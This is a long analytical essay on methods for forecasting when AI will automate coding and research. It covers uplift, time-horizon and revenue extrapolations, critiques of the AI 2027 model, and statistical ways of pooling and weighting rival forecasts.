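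The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, makes it easier to compare these anchors. In August, it was rising by about 15 points a year. Revenue at the leading AI company has grown tenfold with every 15-point rise, and the 80% time horizon has doubled with about every five points. At that pace, a year of progress multiplies revenue by about ten and the time horizon by about eight.

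Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on factors other than capability, such as profit margins and the share of computing power that a company devotes to customers. The forecasters also expect revenue growth to slow. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they put current growth at five- to sevenfold, so each further tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. They also have to guess what the company's revenue would be when it could replace its programmers.

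Uplift gets the most weight. Lifland and colleagues argue that the uplift at which a company no longer needs human coders is easier to guess than the corresponding time horizon or revenue. They also expect uplift to grow almost exponentially, whereas people disagree strongly about how the time horizon will grow. They concede that the time horizon is easier to measure.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo had already written that uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate "if only we had the data". He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because building tasks and paying people to complete them costs more as the tasks get longer.

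### Working out a date from uplift

The simplified version of the uplift model has three inputs and fits in one line:

months until AC = *D* × log₂((*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*_now − 1)).

*U*_now is today's uplift, *U*_AC is the uplift at which AC arrives, and *D* is the number of months in which uplift minus one doubles. You subtract one because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Going from a 10% to a 20% speed-up therefore counts as one doubling, and so does going from 100% to 200%.

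Kokotajlo's median inputs (an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and five months per doubling) give the 21 months mentioned earlier. Counted from August 2026, that puts AC in May 2028.

Kokotajlo arrived at an uplift of 2 by weighing sources that disagree. A METR study measured uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff's estimates had a geometric mean of 4 in April 2026. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole, and the uplift for coding was probably higher.

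The doubling time rests on less evidence. Two Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, gave uplifts of 1.25 and 4. Uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings in seven months. The model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was well ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, so the forecasters calculated as if it had come out when the trend would have predicted, which lengthens the doubling time from two months to about 3.5. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median from people chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Two such points are a weak basis for a growth rate, so Kokotajlo's slower estimate of five months seems sensible.

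Changing the inputs gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 100 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 2.7 | May 2027 |

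The figure of 32 is the median uplift at AC in the full model. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the full model does not account for a company being able to use AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people. The change moves the date by less than four months, and even an uplift of 100 adds only a year.

Today's uplift matters more. With the same five-month doubling time, moving from the lowest estimate to the highest brings AC forward by about 31 months. So this method replaces a hard question about the future with a hard one about the present. This is an improvement because AI companies could answer the question about the present with better studies.

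If employees consistently exaggerate how much AI helps them, the forecast is off by a limited amount. Suppose they always report twice the true value of (uplift − 1). The doubling time stays the same, because the exaggeration inflates both surveys equally, and AC arrives one doubling later than forecast. The error becomes serious only if the exaggeration grows between surveys, since some of the measured growth in uplift is then not real.

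A commenter on the August post pointed out that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without people. If programmers work twenty times faster because AI does everything except one indispensable step, firing them still stops the work. The full model handles this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually reaches every task. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, some important tasks would always be left for people, and AC would never arrive. The forecasters consider that unrealistic, and in the long run they are probably right. But the upper end of the curve determines how long the last few tasks take to automate, and today's uplift data contain little information about it.

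The full model also allows for changes in the growth of computing power and for AI's contribution to its own development, so its result can differ from that of the one-line formula. In August, after their own corrections, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their medians span more than two years even though they share one model and discuss its inputs with each other.

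### What dominates the time-horizon version

In the time-horizon version, the date depends mostly on the shape of the curve and on where you stop.

METR's original method measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. It then fits a curve to the AI's success rate across tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the AI succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon) or 80% of the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons that grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

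A steady exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the AI Futures Project prefers a curve that bends upward, on which each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. In December 2025, replacing this curve with a plain exponential moved Kokotajlo's date for AC five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the plain exponential gave 2030.

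It also isn't clear what time horizon counts as AC. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AC would require a horizon of 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, or 10.2 doublings. The choice between them changes the forecast date less if horizons grow faster. If every doubling takes four months, the 10.2 doublings take almost three and a half years. If the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, they take a little over two years.

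Measurement error adds more uncertainty. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR without a good upper limit. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The estimate that seemed to show AI speeding up in early 2026 was also one of the least certain on the chart.

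### Many curves through the same points

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*, the predecessor of the current one. Its forecasters had given a weight of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

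*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T*.

With *T* at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon, so the curve would reach infinity on the same day whether it started from 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

titotal's broader objection was that the data couldn't choose between curves. There were only eleven points. titotal fitted this type of curve and a gentler one, each with three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit was negligible. But one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would reach the horizons that two of the *AI 2027* forecasters had chosen as the mark of a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than AC. Nikola Jurkovic had chosen six weeks and Lifland ten years.

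| Story behind the curve | Reaches six weeks | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth that speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

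titotal endorsed none of them. Since then, the data have ruled some out. METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is four doublings in 14 months, or one every three and a half months. The two fastest curves needed far more than that by mid-2026. The pace since 2019, about one doubling every seven months, would have produced only one hour. Steady growth at the recent pace fits best so far, but a curve that bends upward a little would fit nearly as well, so the question that moved Kokotajlo's date by five years is still open.

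In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the same points. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, the most important of which was a bug in how they had calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. At the halfway point to a superhuman coder, their code had AI speeding up progress about 3.1-fold instead of the intended 1.9-fold or so. The code took the geometric mean of the starting and ending values, 1.1 and 8.5, when it should have subtracted one from each, taken the geometric mean of the results, and added the one back. Fixing this moved their median date about nine months later.

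With the other corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the time-horizon version's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters call such revisions normal, and they may be right, but a model whose median moves by more than two years when outsiders check its code should have wider error bars than the code produces.

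They kept the upward-bending curve and wrote that they should have given it more weight. One of their arguments is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, the curve has to become vertical somewhere, which a steady exponential never does. titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, since even a thousand-year task would be a staggering achievement. The disagreement is partly about what the horizon measures. If it measures a task's inherent difficulty, there will always be harder tasks, but if it measures how long people take on the tasks they can do, an AI can eventually succeed at all of them.

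The other argument is that progress on long tasks should carry over from one length to the next. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning and error-correction. titotal thought the opposite could be true for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones.

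The infinite-horizon argument seems sound, but it only establishes that the curve must bend eventually. Lifland's intuition, from experience with coding projects, was that the bend would become substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. No model had been tested at those lengths when he wrote that, so the most influential assumption in the time-horizon version rested on an argument about task lengths for which there was no data.

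titotal doubted that a better model could do without such assumptions, and argued that with sparse, noisy data a more complicated model is often worse. The December 2025 version gives some support to that worry. With the forecasters' median inputs, it moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters attribute two years of the delay to a smaller effect from AI's own contribution to research, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, one to treating the computing power for experiments as a separate input, and about one to new estimates of other inputs. Most of the shift came from rethinking the model, not from new observations of AI. Still, the forecasters could list its causes, which nobody can do for a change in gut feeling.

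### Minutes inside the companies

Even a perfect forecast of METR's time horizon would be of limited use if the time horizon measured the wrong thing. METR has listed ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task automatically, no task involves working with anyone else, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

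In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam measured the difference using data OpenAI and Google had published on how often their own AI agents succeed at internal tasks of various lengths. He found that the agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores were about six hours for Google, 41 times Naam's figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

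Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer takes, while someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, a factor of three or four, or about two doublings, remains unexplained. Forecasters can also allow for a constant gap by requiring a longer horizon, which is why Lifland required ten years in the *AI 2027* model. Jurkovic required a horizon 80 times shorter, so the two forecasters already disagreed by more than the gap Naam found.

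A difference in growth rates would be more damaging, because no fixed allowance can correct for it. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the METR trend implied, and that the gap is therefore widening. But four months is a short period, in which the METR trend predicts only about one doubling. The tasks may also have become harder, since people tend to give AI harder jobs as it improves, and that would hold down the success rate even if the AI were getting much better.

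METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), supports some of Naam's case. It extended the test to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, so coding benchmarks may overstate progress toward an AI researcher that must choose its own problems. This matters more for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) than for AC.

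Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, used Naam's argument in November against a critic who had cited METR, ECI and another benchmark as evidence for very short timelines. The best evidence against Naam's argument is the speed of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up that large by November, even using Kokotajlo's inputs, and they brought their forecasts forward. METR's estimate suggests that their model underestimated the pace of progress, although Naam's evidence suggests that it greatly overestimated it.

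Both could be right about what they measured. An agent that is reliable only on short tasks can still save people a lot of time if they can check its work quickly and run it again when it fails. The evidence on each side is incomplete. Naam points out that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. OpenAI's and Google's task data don't show how much faster their researchers are working.

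## How are several distributions combined into one?

A forecaster who has tried both reference classes and causal models has several distributions that disagree. Combining them into one, which statisticians call pooling, requires a set of weights and a formula. The two standard formulas can give very different results.

### The linear pool and the geometric pool

The linear pool, or mixture, is a weighted average of probabilities:

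*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. The geometric pool averages odds instead. You turn each probability into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), average the logarithms,

log *o* = *w*₁ log *o*₁ + *w*₂ log *o*₂ + … + *w*ₙ log *o*ₙ,

and turn the result back into a probability, *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*).

Suppose one forecast gives TAI a 1% chance of arriving by some year, another gives it 50%, and you weight them equally. The linear pool averages the probabilities and gives 25.5%. The geometric pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1/99 and 1, which is about 0.1, or a probability of about 9%.

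If the lower forecast drops from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool barely moves, to 25.0%, but the geometric pool falls to 1%.

The linear pool makes sense if one of the forecasts comes from a correct model and you don't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the model behind the 50% figure is correct, then the chance of TAI is at least 25%, however low the other figure is. The geometric pool makes more sense if each number comes from someone who has already weighed the evidence, including the chance of being wrong. Such a person needs very strong evidence to say 0.01%, and the linear pool discards most of that information.

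The two pools also update differently on new evidence. Suppose you get evidence that is five times as likely if TAI is coming by the year in question. The 1% forecast should rise to 4.8% and the 50% forecast to 83%. The geometric pool gives 33% whether you pool or update first. The linear pool gives 63% if you pool first and 44% if you update first. If one of the two models is right, 63% is correct, because the evidence was more likely under the 50% model, whose weight should rise to about 74%. A linear pool therefore requires updating the weights as well as the forecasts.

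*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool as an all-purpose rule. Its main objection to geometric pooling is that it can produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the other two. Exactly one outcome must happen, but averaging the log odds gives each of them 32.5%, which adds up to 97.4%.

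The same problem affects timelines. Suppose one forecaster gives TAI a 60% chance before 2030, 30% in the 2030s and 10% later, and another gives 10%, 30% and 60%. They agree about the 2030s, so the linear pool gives 30% for that decade. The geometric pool has three answers:

- Pooling the odds for the 2030s alone gives 30%.
- Pooling all three periods and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 38%.
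- Pooling the cumulative probabilities at the end of 2029 and the end of 2039, then subtracting, gives 42%.

If you pool geometrically, you should therefore use the same version for the whole curve. Epoch AI used a continuous equivalent of the second version.

People who prefer the geometric pool mostly cite its accuracy. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, against 0.122 for the linear pool. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated forecasters who had each followed the same developing story up to a different, unknown point. Those who had seen more of the story tended to have more extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds worked better. The advantage on Metaculus is small and comes from human forecasts on questions that could be settled, so it is weak evidence about how to pool rival models of TAI.

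A sensible default is to pool rival models linearly and other people's considered forecasts geometrically. The distinction is not sharp, since a model reflects its author's judgment and a person may be repeating a model. In unclear cases, a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% is a reason to pool linearly, because a single 0% brings a geometric pool to 0%, however little weight it has. Explicit models produce such numbers easily, as with the infinite time horizon that titotal criticized.

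### Pooling curves instead of medians

Suppose one model has a median wait of 7 years for TAI, another has a median of 140 years, and you weight them equally. To keep the mathematics simple, assume that in each model the chance of TAI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is constant.

| | Median wait | Chance of waiting over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Short model | 7 years | under 0.01% |
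| Long model | 140 years | 61% |
| Average of the two medians | 73.5 years | none given |
| Linear pool | 23 years | 30% |
| Geometric pool | 13 years | 0.6% |

The average of the medians, 73.5 years, is much later than the median of the linear pool, which gives a 65% chance that TAI will have arrived by then. They differ because the short model puts nearly all of its probability in the first few decades, while the long model spreads its probability over centuries.

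The linear pool keeps the tails of both models. If a model has weight *w* and gives a probability *q* to some range of dates, the pool gives at least *w* × *q* to that range. Here the long model has half the weight and gives a 61% chance of a wait of more than a century, which accounts for the pool's 30%. The geometric pool multiplies the two curves, so it gives a date a high probability only if neither model gives it a very low one. The short model gives almost no probability to a wait of more than a century, so the geometric pool does too.

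If you think either model could be right, the geometric result is badly overconfident, because it turns a 50% chance that a slow model is right into a 0.6% chance of a slow outcome. This is also a reason not to combine a causal model with a base rate by picking a date between them. A mixture of a fast model and a slow one can have two peaks, and both models may give the dates between those peaks a low probability.

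### Epoch AI's 2023 exercise

Epoch AI used both pools in its January 2023 review. It divided ten forecasts into five from explicit models and five from people's judgment. Eight staff members gave each forecast a weight, which was meant to reflect how likely a model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, or how likely the people were to be well calibrated. Epoch AI then averaged the eight sets of weights.

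Most of the forecasts gave probabilities for only a few dates, so Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible right-skewed curve, to each of them and used the curves to estimate the probabilities for other dates.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
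| Growth phases | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole-brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| **People** | | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
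| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Geometric pool | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

Eight members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, took part. The Metaculus figure combined forecasts from 314 people in October 2022. The AI Impacts survey received responses from 738 machine-learning researchers, 17% of those contacted. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had written a series of posts on the subject. The whole-brain emulation model estimates when the computers, money, scanning technology and neuroscience needed to simulate a human brain will each be available, and uses the latest of those dates.

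Epoch AI pooled the models' forecasts linearly because each model starts from different assumptions. The combined chance of TAI by a given year is then the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by the chance that each model's assumptions hold. Epoch AI pooled the people's forecasts geometrically because they were already all-things-considered.

The medians of the resulting forecasts differ by 44 years. The people who made forecasts used information that none of the models included, and Epoch AI suspected that they were relying heavily on recent progress in machine learning.

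The models' pool has a late median mostly because of the models with long timelines. Applying the weights directly to the table gives a 49% chance that TAI arrives after 2100 or never. The three outside-view models contribute 38 of those 49 points, although they have less than half of the weight. The biological anchors model contributes most of the probability before 2030. The pool's 27% chance of TAI by 2050 is a compromise between 47% from one model and about 10% from several others, and we shouldn't expect the truth to resemble that compromise.

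Epoch AI warned that the combined dates were sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive to the pooling method. The example with two models clearly shows this sensitivity to method in the tail. For the chance of TAI by 2050, though, the weights seem to matter more. Applying the weights to the table and pooling the odds gives 24%, compared with 29% from the linear pool. With the linear pool, individual staff members' weights give anything from 16% to 41%, depending mostly on how much they trusted the biological anchors model. Someone combining models alone doesn't have the benefit of averaging eight people's weights.

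For the people's forecasts, neither the weights nor the pooling method makes much difference to the probability by 2050. The eight sets of weights give between 54% and 59%, and the linear and geometric pools both give 57%.

One technical problem with the exercise is that the fitted curves can introduce beliefs that nobody stated. Karnofsky gave TAI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI could fit a curve only to the last two, and that curve gives a 24% chance of TAI by 2030. This doesn't strictly contradict Karnofsky's estimates, but it is an odd reading of them. Epoch AI warned that the curve would miss important parts of what Karnofsky believed. Fitting also changed the models' pool, which gives 8%, 27% and 54% for the three dates with the fitted curves and 6%, 29% and 51% with the published points.

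Another problem is that some of the five models' assumptions can be true together. Whole-brain emulation and machine learning are two routes to the same milestone, and both could work. If you fully believed both the emulation model and the biological anchors model, and thought the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one had succeeded by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. This is higher than either model's figure, which a weighted average of the two could never be. Epoch AI suggested treating the emulation model as an upper limit on the date in case other methods fail. This hardly matters when the emulation model has a weight of 0.03, but it would matter a lot to someone who took both routes seriously.

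Epoch AI left the two pools separate. Averaging them would give about 42% by 2050, but it would count some of the evidence twice. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of the biological anchors model, and the other forecasters had access to the models too.

### Extremizing

Both kinds of pool can be too cautious when the forecasters know different things. Suppose two experts start at 50% and collect evidence separately, and each finds evidence that is three times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will. Each expert now says 25%, and either pool also gives 25%. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would say 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

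To correct for this, forecasting researchers often extremize the pooled forecast, meaning they push it away from 50%. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the example, a power of 2 turns odds of 1/3 into the correct odds of 1/9.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons why extremizing helps in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Each forecaster stays close to 50% to allow for what they don't know, although the group knows more. Random errors also pull an average of probabilities toward the middle, because someone whose forecast should be 97% has much more room to err downward than upward. The second effect arguably disappears when you average log odds, but the first remains.

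The evidence that extremizing works comes from forecasting tournaments. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested an extremized geometric pool with one adjustable number on forecasts of world events by more than 1,300 people. It had a lower squared error than the plain geometric pool, which beat the average and the median. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected each person's forecasts and then averaged the log odds. This cut the squared error by 26.7% compared with a simple average and did better on 86% of the questions.

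Extremizing an AI timeline is much riskier, because the correction assumes that forecasters started at 50%, and the right direction depends on where they actually started. Suppose two researchers both start from the 2.6% that Davidson's formula gives for AGI in the ten years from 2026, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 25%. Each researcher's evidence must be about 12.5 times as likely if AGI arrives in that period as if it doesn't. Together, the two findings give 81%, but extremizing the 25% would have moved it to 10%. If both researchers had instead read the same paper, the right answer would be 25%.

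*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) attributes differences between forecasts to people having different information and using it differently. How far you should extremize the combined forecast then depends on how much information the forecasters share. For timelines the overlap is large, since most forecasters read the same benchmark results and the same few models. One person's own methods overlap even more, because that person has already seen everything that went into each of them.

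The power also has to come from a track record. Researchers running tournaments can choose the one that would have worked best on hundreds of resolved questions, but nobody has hundreds of resolved questions about the arrival of TAI. Even with a track record, the chosen power may not carry over to new questions. On the Metaculus questions mentioned above, raising the pooled odds to the power 2.5 left the squared error almost unchanged but clearly worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more harshly.

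The illustrative curve tabulated earlier has a median of 2031 and an 80% interval from 2028 to about 2054. Extremizing it by squaring the odds for each year barely changes the median but narrows the interval to 2029–2039. The chance of a date after 2056, or never, falls from 8% to under 1%. These changes reflect no new information, so someone pooling their own methods should not extremize the result.

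### When three methods agree

For their August 2026 forecasts, Lifland and colleagues each ran the model with time horizons, coding uplift and revenue in turn and combined the results in a weighted mixture. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave similar dates. He was struck that they had agreed "independently", since he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied.

A fourth method, comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a similar result. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measure. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and had AC arriving at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of that pace, AC would take 1.75/0.75, or 2.33 years, and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo adopted the model's result for AC, moved it one month earlier because of the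 scenario comparison, and became "slightly more confident" because the three methods agreed.

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. All three methods here use the same simulation, with the same assumptions about investment, chip supply and AI's contribution to research. They differ only in how they set the level of capability at which AC arrives. If chip production falls short, all three dates move later and the methods still agree.

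The methods also rely on the same person's judgment. Kokotajlo estimated how long a time horizon, how much revenue and how large an uplift a company would have when AC arrived. Nobody has observed any of these, so a general feeling that AC is about a year away could influence all three guesses. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Guessing the inputs without calculating the resulting dates helps, but people who have worked with a model for years have a good idea of which inputs produce early dates.

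You can estimate how much three overlapping methods are worth. Suppose *n* methods have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

If the methods were independent, the variance would be σ²/*n*. So the *n* methods are worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For three methods with a correlation of 0.8, that is 3/2.6, or about 1.15.

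| Correlation between errors | 3 methods count as | 10 methods count as | Any number count as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number can have a low ceiling however many sources you add. The ceiling in the table is 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.8, going from three methods to ten of the same kind adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent method.

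The forecaster has to choose the correlation *r* by judgment, and the combined forecast depends heavily on it. The combined forecast in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* is also quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. One way to guess *r* is to estimate how much of their error the methods share. If mistakes in the shared simulation and in the forecaster's general outlook typically shift every date by two years, and each method's own weaknesses shift its date by another year, then the shared variance is 4 and each method's own variance is 1, so *r* is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

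You can also estimate the correlation by asking how early you would expect one method to be if another turned out to be two years too early. An answer of about 19 months implies a correlation of 0.8. People seem to make such judgments fairly consistently. In experiments by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, people gave less variable answers when they stated correlations directly than when they used other elicitation methods. Averaging the answers from several elicitation methods could improve them further.

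Averaging three methods with a correlation of 0.8 narrows the range of uncertainty by about 7%, compared with 42% if they were independent. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, or 39 months, and 7% of that is less than three months. A mixture doesn't narrow the range when the methods agree, because mixing three identical curves returns the same curve. So a slight but not a large increase in confidence beyond the mixture's is defensible.

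Close agreement can even be a sign of dependence. Suppose two methods each have a typical error of two years. If they are independent, the chance that their dates fall within six months of each other is 14%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance is 31%. Surprisingly close agreement is therefore a reason to be a little more suspicious that the methods share a mistake.

Less than three months later, METR's estimate of the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic revealed a mistake of this kind. The three methods had produced similar results, but they shared a model that assigned a very low probability to such a speed-up.

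The November update by Lifland and colleagues again compares several methods, this time for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of the AI-driven speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste, its judgment about what to try next | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up in research per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
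| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The six methods that appear to make a strong case for 2027 share some of their evidence. The filtered model uses METR's estimate directly. The extrapolation of research automation uses a graph that Anthropic published, and the productivity extrapolation uses staff self-reports. Davidson's date also depends on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion in AI progress. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest influence on their new forecasts. If METR has misjudged how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from AI, several of these dates will be wrong in the same direction.

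## How much weight should each view get?

Suppose your causal model gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving within ten years, and Davidson's formula gives it 2.6%. A linear pool with 80% of the weight on the formula gives 19%. Swapping the weights gives 69%. People who have thought hard about this choice disagree about which should get more weight.

### The record of base rates

One argument for the outside view is that people predict poorly without it. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students how long they would take to finish their theses. The average guess was 34 days, which rose to 49 when the students imagined everything going as badly as possible. They took 55 days on average, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted.

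Students in another experiment expected to finish an assignment ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the experimenters asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline. Like Fox on Kahneman's curriculum team, they knew the base rate but didn't use it in their forecast.

Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of outside views about AI, recommends them for cases like these. In *Planning Fallacy*, he advises asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever is special about yours. He warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" and tells you to believe it.

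Flyvbjerg turned this advice into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes a reference class of 172 completed road projects. In 40% of them, costs ran over by at most 10%, and in 80% by at most 32%. A planner who accepts a one-in-five chance of going over budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate. The UK's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

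A planner can still argue that a particular road is different, but according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or come with "very robust, reliable and clear evidence" for the difference.

Tetlock's research on political forecasting supports the same approach. The best forecasters in his 2005 study, whom he called foxes, tended to combine many rough comparisons. Drawing on later forecasting tournaments, he advised starting from a base rate and then adjusting for the particulars.

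### Does the record transfer to AI?

In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), Flyvbjerg expects the outside view to be more accurate for most projects, but he concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. AGI forecasters have no past AGIs to use as a reference class like the 172 roads Flyvbjerg could look up.

The planning fallacy may not apply to most AI forecasters. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. The head of an AI company who forecasts its progress is much like the students who predicted when they would finish their own theses. Cotra was forecasting other people's work, and her date now looks too late. The planning fallacy is therefore a reason to discount Amodei's dates, but a much weaker reason to discount those of outside researchers.

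Skill in forecasting tournaments may not transfer to AI timelines either. Samotsvety (2023) cautions that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cautions that all the forecasting groups it reviews may be good at predicting near-term events without being good at predicting radically new ones.

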